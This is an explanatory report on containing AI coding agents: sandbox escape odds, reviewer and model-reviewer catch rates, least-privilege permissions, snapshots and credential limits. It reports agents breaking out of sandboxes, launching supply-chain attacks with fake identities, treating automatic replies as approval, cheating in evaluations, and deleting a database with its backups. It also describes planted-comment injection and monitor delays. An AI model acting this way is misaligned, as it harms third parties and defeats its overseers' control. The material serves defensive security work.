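Suppose a compartment can use five services, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in each one during a year. If any one flaw is enough to reach the internet, the chance that the agent gets out is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

Removing three of the services reduces this to 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If the operator instead keeps all five but puts a firewall behind them, and the agent has the same 5% chance of defeating the firewall, it needs both a flaw in a service and a flaw in the firewall:

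0.226 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1%

These percentages are invented, and the last result holds only if the failures are independent. If the same stolen credential opens both the service and the firewall, the second barrier adds almost nothing. Agents that share discoveries also make several failures in a row more likely. OpenAI's agents combined several flaws in July, so a second barrier makes escape harder but does not rule it out.

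OpenAI adopted this principle in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a design in which compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and another around the group of servers. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, including the package server. It says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

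The best evidence on whether the design works comes from OpenAI's own red team. According to the statement in ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. This is encouraging but does not rule out routes that are hard to use or that the monitors would notice. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October. It now repeats the attacks continuously, which should help catch new configuration mistakes. No outside group has published a comparable test of the finished system.

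OpenAI also replayed the July activity to test its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a large improvement on eleven and a half days. However, OpenAI had studied the same incident closely while improving its monitoring, so detecting it was probably easier than detecting an unfamiliar attack would be. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

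The developer can use simpler measures for a single repair. She can download the packages in advance, start the guest without an internet connection, confirm that it can't reach an outside site, and copy the result out at the end. But unless the model runs on her own computer, the agent runtime still needs a connection to the model's provider. She can send that traffic through a small relay outside the guest that holds her account key and contacts only the provider. She should also check whether any tools the provider runs on its own servers can open web pages, because the agent could use them to reach the internet through the provider's connection.

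## Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

A reviewer protects the developer only by refusing harmful requests. According to company statistics, users refuse few requests of any kind. In experiments where researchers planted harmful requests, people approved from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of them.

### What users approve

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, and Anthropic concludes that many people click through individual prompts by reflex.

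The approval rate is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch harmful actions, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 of the 1,000, which could include all five harmful requests or none. The figure for plans is also hard to interpret, since people may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

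Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

People also approve less by hand as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users, so some may have switched from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in is little help if the agent has already done something irreversible. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*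 (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). These reports can't show how often reviewers prevented harm, because people rarely report deletions they stopped.

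Similar problems predate agents. A 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), found that few people noticed or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. Other research found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar ones. This is habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. Research on browser warnings found that their design strongly affects whether people heed them, so habituation does not make every warning useless.

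Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic did not report whether its staff reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Experiments with planted problems

Anthropic's August article describes the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving the dangerous command had no effect. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

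Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only the actions a model flagged, and a third set rules in advance.

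Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and compared four kinds of prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers review an agent's finished code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect but still passed the visible tests.

| Study and form of review | Problems caught | Time spent |
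|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one dangerous command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 142 seconds for 18 actions |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds per request |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds per request |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39.4% | 10.8 minutes when caught, 5.8 when missed |

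The low result in Anthropic's study is probably closer to ordinary use in one respect, because harmful requests are rare at work and each tester saw only one. People who see a harmful request every second or third time have more reason to look for the next. Participants in the other two approval studies also refused 5.9% and 8.3% of the legitimate actions, while Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, so the participants may have been more suspicious than people at work. However, Anthropic's testers had none of their own files at risk, and the company was testing a product it wanted to make the default.

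The studies also differ in what they count as a problem. Yan's seven actions include calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Many users would probably welcome the call. Excluding it, the group asked to approve or block each action blocked the other six 67.6% of the time. Those six included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved far fewer harmful requests when the screen showed more information. In the study's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. Showing the original instruction and a log of earlier steps cut approvals of harmful requests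 from 55.0% to 32.5%. The best prompt also explained how those steps led to the current request, and cut approvals to 24.2%. That further drop could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8.

More explanation doesn't always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues found the same overconfidence in programmers, who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. More skilled Python programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

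Reviewers also become less attentive as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that a single success can be enough to make people relax. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited resource, so that asking reviewers about too many actions eventually lowers protection. This relationship comes from a simulation, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from real reviewers.

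People do even worse when nothing prompts them to check. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others.

The most favourable evidence for human supervision comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to parts of the page the agent wasn't using.

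### How often model reviewers are wrong

Now that Claude Code's model reviewer is on by default, on every plan according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), its error rate matters more to many users than their own. Published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test of Claude Code's model reviewer | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
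| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The first four results come from Anthropic, and the last comes from an independent test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The cases in that test were chosen to be hard, and many of the risky actions were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer does not check. The 81% therefore measures the whole arrangement, not the reviewer alone.

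The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

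Anthropic's reviewer could have missed fewer harmful actions by interrupting the agent more often. It works in two stages. The first is quick and cautious. It missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but also flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 5 actions in 1,000 are harmful, the complete system would stop about four of them, along with about four harmless ones. A false alarm is usually a minor problem because the agent tries another way.

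The model caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with the model alone to 89.6%. But the testers worked on unfamiliar code, so they could not use private knowledge, such as which recordings are the only copy. Supporters of human approval claim this knowledge as its main advantage, and the experiment did not test it.

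Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. But users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

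When a model only flags suspicious actions, a person still decides whether they go ahead. In Yan's second group, the model flagged all 7 excessive actions and 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. Participants approved 46% of the excessive actions it flagged.

### A reviewer against a compartment

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 5 are harmful. Four would damage something inside the compartment's scope, such as the customer's recordings, and one targets something outside it, the developer's saved passwords. These numbers are invented.

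A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions lets 2 of the 5 through on average, and without a compartment those 2 run with the developer's full access. A compartment without a reviewer lets through the 4 that fall inside its scope and blocks the fifth unless the boundary fails. The reviewer lets fewer through, but the comparison also depends on how much damage each action does.

Let H be the number of harmful actions, s the share aimed inside the scope, c the share that the reviewer catches and e the chance that an action aimed outside gets past the boundary. Let Dᵢ and Dₒ be the average damage from an action aimed inside and outside. If the reviewer is equally good at catching both kinds, the expected damage is:

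- with the reviewer alone, H(1 − c)[sDᵢ + (1 − s)Dₒ]
- with the compartment alone, H[sDᵢ + (1 − s)eDₒ]

Suppose e is 1%, damage from each action aimed inside the compartment takes an hour to repair, and recovering from stolen passwords takes 50 hours. The expected loss is then 0.4 × (4 + 50), or 21.6 hours, with the reviewer and 4 + (0.01 × 50), or 4.5 hours, with the compartment. If each action aimed inside instead destroys 20 hours of work, the expected loss is 52 hours with the reviewer and 80.5 hours with the compartment.

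The compartment does better when

Dₒ/Dᵢ > sc / [(1 − s)(1 − c − e)]

as long as e is less than 1 − c. If the boundary fails as often as the reviewer does, the compartment never does better. The number of harmful actions cancels out. The next table keeps s at 80% and e at 1%, and uses catch rates from the experiments next to the invented 60%.

| Share the reviewer catches | Let through, out of 5 | The compartment does better if damage outside is at least |
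|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 4.3 | 0.6 times the damage inside |
| 45% (Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt) | 2.8 | 3.3 times |
| 60% (invented) | 2.0 | 6.2 times |
| 89% (Anthropic's model reviewer) | 0.6 | 36 times |

The scope matters as much as the reviewer. If the operator narrows the scope so that it includes only 2 of the 5 harmful actions, the threshold for the 60% reviewer drops from 6.2 to about 1. Boundary strength matters less in this example, since raising e from 1% to 10% with the original scope raises the threshold only from 6.2 to 8. It matters much more when the reviewer is very good, because the compartment then has little left to improve on.

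The formula is somewhat unfair to the compartment, because it ignores the extra harm that a malicious package can do on the developer's laptop.

### Free action inside, approval at the exits

An operator can combine isolation with human review by letting the agent act freely inside the compartment and requiring approval only for actions that reach outside it, as Codex does by default. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 products that require approval while the agent runs, and most of them still require it for each command or call.

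Reviewing 1,000 prompts at 16.3 seconds each takes about four and a half hours. If sandboxing removes 84% of them, the remaining 160 take 43 minutes. Even if the developer spent 33.2 seconds on each, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, the review would take an hour and a half.

With a 60% reviewer at the exits, however, the action aimed at the passwords gets through 40% of the time instead of 1%, and nobody reviews the four harmful actions inside. In the simple model above, this arrangement does better than reviewing everything only if the reviewer catches more at the exits than she would have caught among all the other prompts. If her catch rate at the exits is cₓ, the condition is

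(1 − s)(cₓ − c)Dₒ > scDᵢ

Anthropic's testers caught 5% of harmful requests when tired and 17% when fresh. If fewer prompts raised the catch rate by that much, approval at the exits would do better once damage outside was more than 1.7 times the damage inside. However, a fresh reviewer would still miss 83% of the harmful requests. Fewer prompts did not help in Yan's study, where people who saw 10 prompts instead of 18 approved slightly more of the excessive actions (46% against 40%). Those sessions contained only about two minutes of decisions, so fatigue may not have had time to matter.

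The operator therefore needs to make exit requests easier to judge, or have some of them decided without the reviewer. Fixed bans, like those in NVIDIA's scheme, limit what a careless approval can allow. Software outside the guest can also record which files were used to make an outgoing file, then show the reviewer that record or block the transfer. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately from their volunteer study. For one agent, it reduced the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. A model can also review exit requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using its model reviewer in an isolated environment.

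Reviewers get no prompt when an agent uses an outbound connection that the operator has already permitted. Anthropic revised its designs after failures involving such connections, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

If the developer downloads her packages in advance and allows no outside connection except the relay to the model's provider, she only has to approve the repaired project. She can then spend far more time on it than she could on each of several hundred commands. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who caught a hidden defect spent nearly 11 minutes on a single function, including time spent fixing the defect.

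## How small a scope can be, and the harm possible inside it

If the developer reviews only the finished project, the agent can do whatever its permissions allow until then. She can prevent some of the possible harm by removing permissions the job doesn't need, such as a key to other projects. But the job also needs some risky permissions. To repair a project, the agent must be able to change its files, which means it can also ruin them.

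Let P be the set of actions the controls permit and N the set the job needs. The excess is P \ N, the permitted actions the job doesn't need. If P were equal to N, there would be no excess, but the agent could still misuse any action in N. If P leaves out part of N, the agent can't finish the job.

### Why permissions rarely fit the job

The developer doesn't know N when she starts. She asked for a project that passes its tests, and until the agent reads the error messages, nobody knows whether that requires changing one line or installing a new database.

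Suppose the job has 20 separate needs (folders, programs, packages and so on) and she has a 95% chance of foreseeing each one. The chance that she foresees all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so almost two jobs in three will stall at least once, even though she misses only one need per job on average. Each stall interrupts her, and the quickest cure is usually a broad permission that prevents similar stalls.

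These exceptions accumulate. If she adds one permission per job and never removes any, an agent that needs 20 permissions could have about 60 after 40 jobs. These numbers are invented, but the rule that let some OpenAI employees' agents run every "python" command is a real exception of this kind.

A permission can also become excessive without anyone changing it. The UK's AISI used to give agents internet access during hacking tests so they could download tools. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In July 2026 some of the agents used the connection to target real people.

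Operators also make mistakes. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error in a later AISI test gave two models more access to a simulated company network than intended. The test had no internet access, so nobody outside was at risk. Pirch and colleagues found that using OpenClaw-style agents securely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge of the system, which many users lack. These agents can also install new skills or modify their own code, so what they need may change after the user has configured them. Models may be able to help check configurations, since AISI has used them to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

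Some permissions are hard to narrow because the operator has to write them at the wrong level of detail. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and no sensible rule about clicks can limit it to commenting on issue 745. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. Those requests have a clearer meaning, so the rules can be much narrower. However, the approach relies on website developers to supply information about their sites, and predicting the right rules from a user's instructions is still a research problem.

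### How much of their access agents use

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) measured excess permissions in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. OpenClaw gives every session the same 15 or more tools, including a shell, whatever the user has asked for. The measure was the share of available tools that an agent used. An agent that summarised a document used one of 15 tools, or 6.7%. The average across 500 generated tasks was 5.3%.

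That average probably exaggerates the excess in ordinary work. The 500 tasks produced only 447 tool calls, so many tasks used none. A hundred of the tasks were attacks, and the model refused 54 of those. A long software repair would use more tools than a one-line request.

The researchers built AgentWarden to narrow the choice. It sorts each session into one of six task types from the user's first message, then offers only the tools for that type. If it can't classify the message with enough confidence, which happened in about 12% of sessions, it offers a cautious set of read-only tools. For summarising, it cut the number of tools from 15 to 4. A separate test of 100 tasks compared three arrangements:

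| Arrangement | Tools available, on average | Tools used, on average | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 13.0 | 1.01 | 7.8% |
| Fixed rules for each task type | 5.8 | 1.00 | 17.7% |
| Learned policy | 4.5 | 1.01 | 22.7% |

Even the learned policy left more than four tools available for each one used. Sorting tasks into types produced most of the improvement, and learning added comparatively little.

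The share of its permissions that an agent uses is also a poor target to optimise, because an agent with one tool may use all of its permissions and still be unable to do the job. The researchers trained the policy with rewards for completing tasks, offering few unused tools and avoiding dangerous calls. In a production trial, both trained versions offered only a memory-search tool for every type of task. AgentWarden detects this failure and returns to its fixed rules. Another component wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write web-server scripts, which the researchers attribute to a small and unbalanced set of training examples.

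AgentWarden would not suit the developer's repair anyway. It lets an agent on a programming task read, write and edit files, but it always blocks the shell, so the agent couldn't run her tests. A count of tools also includes a shell as a single permission, though an agent can do almost anything with it.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, AgentWarden lowered the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. The planted instructions arrived in e-mails and files, which AgentWarden doesn't inspect. If a job requires an e-mail tool, an attacker can use it too, so removing the other tools makes little difference. The paper is a preprint, and its figures for the improvement in real sessions contradict each other (337% and 952%), so the counts of available and used tools are more useful.

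Excess permissions matter in practice. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real-world attacks on agents and classed at least four as violations of least privilege, including one that leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin. Narrower permissions would probably have limited the damage in those cases, even where they would not have stopped the agent from following a planted instruction.

### Four kinds of harm within the permissions

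An agent can delete or corrupt anything it has permission to change. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database also deleted the backups. This made the mistake much more serious, because the company might otherwise have reversed it quickly.

An agent can send anything it can read to any destination it can contact. During AISI's July test, an agent running one company's model left a GitHub token where anyone could read it. OpenAI reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then found and used it. The test's operators had given both agents internet access, so neither had to break out of anything.

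An agent may also be able to leak information that its operator never knowingly gave it. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw in a sandbox and taking steps to hide whose sandbox it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Similarly, a developer who removes her passwords from a guest may still leave her own, her employer's and her customers' names in the project's history.

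When an agent uses valid credentials on a remote service, the service does the work on its own computers. The local hypervisor can cut the connection, but it can't distinguish a legitimate request from a harmful one or control what the service does next. OpenAI reports a case much like Anthropic's, also in tests run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the test machines were left online by mistake. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, found credentials there and used them to operate it. OpenAI believes the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

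The malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 real systems because people or programs there installed it. An agent with no network connection can cause the same kind of harm by putting harmful code or files in the finished project, which runs with whatever rights the developer gives it.

One kind of harm can lead to another. For example, a leaked key lets a stranger delete data, and a malicious package can collect more keys. To judge how much harm a permission could allow, an operator therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with the results, including through any permitted services that the agent compromises.

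### Two tests of limits set by instruction

An operator who can't narrow an agent's permissions can still tell it what to leave alone. Two sets of AISI tests in 2026 suggest that such instructions only weakly limit highly capable models. In both, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. The results therefore don't show how often the public versions would disregard such instructions.

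The July test covered seven models and 122 runs. Agents worked in virtual machines with open internet access and had to break into simulated company networks to retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use). It submitted the code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

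The 10 runs comprised 9 of the 43 with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. These figures are a weak basis for comparing models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left on GitHub.

The virtual machines worked as intended, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. All the problem behaviour went through a connection AISI had opened on purpose. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped everything within about an hour.

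The agents went against AISI's intentions more clearly than they broke its instructions. According to OpenAI, the task description listed the simulated networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but gave no instructions on how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. Some descriptions also contained an error that led agents to believe they could not finish the task within its scope. The error doesn't fully explain their behavior, since some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

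AISI's September test kept everything inside a simulation, with no internet access. According to the Italian news site Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts before it continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on simulated software outside the test's scope:

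| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then tightened the wording, limiting the model to a named set of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In some of those cases, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step does not restrain an agent that can treat a non-answer as approval, so the software around the agent has to block the action until somebody approves it.

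AISI thinks the test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The 29.2% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary work, because an agent that has just read about a series of failures is more likely to look for an unusual route than one starting an ordinary job.

OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and says in a separate safety overview that Astra is significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorized transactions. The security vendor Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings that point the other way. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may be more careful in everyday office work and also more persistent and more capable when a hacking task goes badly.

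Other results make it unlikely that clearer wording would solve the problem. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations at least occasionally. AISI counts an action as cheating if it helps the model achieve the task's goal and is either out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

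After the July incident, AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work and edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). The model would agree that attacking was harmful and then attack anyway, often after reasoning that the target must be simulated. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, but an operator can't easily tell in advance which model will follow an instruction under pressure.

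AISI now plans to justify each grant of internet access instead of allowing it by default, and to build finer network controls and live monitoring into these tests. Its agents had needed the internet only to download tools, so a store of approved tools might have been enough. The institute is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, a precaution that makes sense for a narrow compartment too. If a missing permission makes the job impossible, the agent should have an easy way to stop and tell the developer. Otherwise, it may spend hours looking for a way around the restriction.

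### Disposable machines and snapshots

A disposable machine is a guest that the operator creates from a clean copy for one job and deletes afterwards. If the developer puts a copy of the project in it and keeps the original elsewhere, the agent can destroy only the copy. Deleting the guest also removes any malicious programs, stolen keys or notes left inside, so the next agent can't use them. It doesn't remove anything an agent stored elsewhere, so a fresh virtual machine for every run would not have prevented AISI's agents from passing on accounts and instructions through GitHub.

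Copies are less convenient for data that keeps changing. If an agent works on yesterday's copy of a customer database, somebody has to merge its changes with today's orders. The operator may instead take snapshots, which record a disk's state so that she can restore it later, and let the agent work on the live system.

Snapshots help only if she notices the damage before they expire. Suppose the system takes one every 15 minutes and keeps each for 24 hours. If she discovers a deletion within a day, she can restore the data and lose at most 15 minutes of other work. If she discovers it after three days, every remaining snapshot was taken after the deletion, so none contains the missing data. She could also keep one snapshot a day for several months, which would take more storage. The agent must not have permission to delete any of the snapshots, wherever she keeps them.

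The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives organisations similar general advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). It recommends tested backups and the ability to isolate and recover a compromised system while critical services keep running. Testing matters because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete.

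A more automatic version would treat the agent's work as a transaction, a group of changes that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) cites Boyang Yan's 2025 proposal for a coding-agent sandbox that works this way. But rolling back the compartment, by snapshot or transaction, cannot recall an e-mail, reverse a payment or remove a package that strangers have already installed.

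### Short-lived credentials and spending limits

For remote services, the operator has to rely on the limits the service itself enforces. The developer could ask for a key that works with one repository, can only propose changes and expires after an hour. If the service offers only keys to a whole account, she can create a second account with access to one project and use that account's key.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied key. If a key remains valid for L hours and its owner needs D hours to discover the theft and cancel the key, the thief can use it for at most the smaller of L and D. If the owner takes three days, the thief can use a 90-day key for up to 72 hours and a one-hour key for up to one hour.

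This calculation assumes that the thief can't get a new key. If the agent can renew its own key, a hijacked agent keeps its access for as long as it runs, and the short lifetime protects only against people who have copied the key elsewhere. An hour is also long enough for a program to delete a repository. A narrow key is therefore safer than a broad one that expires quickly, though an operator can often make a key both narrow and short-lived.

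A spending limit reduces the damage when an agent buys services or runs up a bill with the model's provider. The limit has to be enforced outside the guest, for example in the provider's account settings or in the relay that carries the agent's messages to the model, because an agent with root access could remove a limit inside the guest.

Limiting the model's budget also limits what the agent can achieve. AISI found that agents' measured capabilities change when it raises the cap on their computing. Mathur reports that in AISI's test with the misconfigured network, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A $200 limit would have stopped at least half of the older model's successful runs before they finished, but would have let at least half of the newer model's finish. If the developer's repair normally costs $5, a $20 limit leaves a reasonable margin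 and makes a long attack harder. The developer would have to lower the limit as models become cheaper.

### Inspection of what leaves

The developer can also limit what leaves the compartment. She can export a list of changed lines and apply it to her own copy of the project, instead of taking the whole guest disk or running the repaired program on her laptop. Malicious programs elsewhere in the guest then stay there.

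She can test those changes in a second disposable guest, using her original tests. If the agent deleted or weakened a test to make the project pass, the original test will still fail. A few simple checks can also flag changes that deserve more attention, such as a new package, an unfamiliar web address, a long block of unreadable text or an edit to the build scripts. If the company already labels its data, those labels can show which customers' information went into the result.

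Human review stopped the malicious code in one of AISI's two tests and failed in the other. In July, the maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it in an isolated environment made for such code. But AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance. In the September simulation, Astra built trust with harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from fake accounts, and the simulated reviewer approved the malicious code, according to Punto Informatico. A reviewer should therefore judge the change itself and give no weight to comments from accounts nobody can identify.

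Reviewers can miss defects even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught only about two in five hidden defects. The developer is more likely to catch a defect in a short list of changes than in a long one, so she should also ask the agent to make only the changes the repair needs.

### The same repair with a broad and a narrow scope

Suppose the developer gives the agent the same repair twice. She allows whatever access is most convenient the first time, then tries to allow only what the job needs.

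| | Broad scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The original project, including the recordings, and three other customers' projects | A copy of the one project, with a small sample of the recordings for the tests |
| Network | The whole internet | A relay that contacts only the model's provider |
| Repository key | Can change 12 repositories and lasts 90 days | None |
| Spending | No limit | $20 |
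| Life of the guest | Several months | One job, with a limit of two hours |
| What leaves | Anything the agent sends or saves | A list of changed lines, which she inspects |

Both guests have equally strong hypervisors. During the job, four things go wrong.

The agent first runs short of disk space and wrongly decides that the project no longer uses the recordings. With the broad scope, it deletes the only copy, but with the narrow scope it can delete only the sample, and she still has the originals.

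The agent then reads a planted comment containing instructions to collect customers' files and keys and send them to an outside address. With the broad scope, the agent can send all four customers' files and a key that an attacker could use for up to 90 days. The narrow guest holds one customer's project and no repository key, and it has no direct connection to the attacker. The agent can still include parts of the project in its messages to the model's provider, but the provider needs much of that text anyway for the model to do the work.

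The repair then needs a package she didn't foresee. With the broad scope, the agent downloads it from the internet and continues, though it may download a malicious one. With the narrow scope, the job stops, and she has to find the package, check it and add it to a new guest, which might take ten minutes.

Finally, the agent makes an error in untested code that handles customers' passwords. With the broad scope, the agent uploads the change to the company's repository, where other machines may run it before anyone has read it. With the narrow scope, nothing leaves until the developer has looked at the changed lines. But if she misses the error, she will install it herself, and the outcome will be much the same as with the broad scope.

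A narrow scope takes more preparation. If an operator spends 15 minutes setting it up to prevent an accident that would take 50 hours to recover from, the setup is worthwhile if the chance of that accident on a given job is above 1 in 200 (0.25/50). Saving the setup as a template could cut preparation for the next job to one minute, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 3,000. Templates therefore make narrow scopes practical for routine work, provided that the operator removes any exceptions added for an earlier job.

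Even with the narrow scope, several things can still go wrong:

- The repaired program may contain an accidental flaw or a deliberate one that the tests and the developer both miss.
- The agent may change the program so that it passes the tests without doing what she wanted.
- The project may contain a forgotten password, which the agent could send to the model's provider or hide in the changed lines. If she then publishes the code, anyone can read it.
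- The agent may use up its two hours and $20 without finishing.
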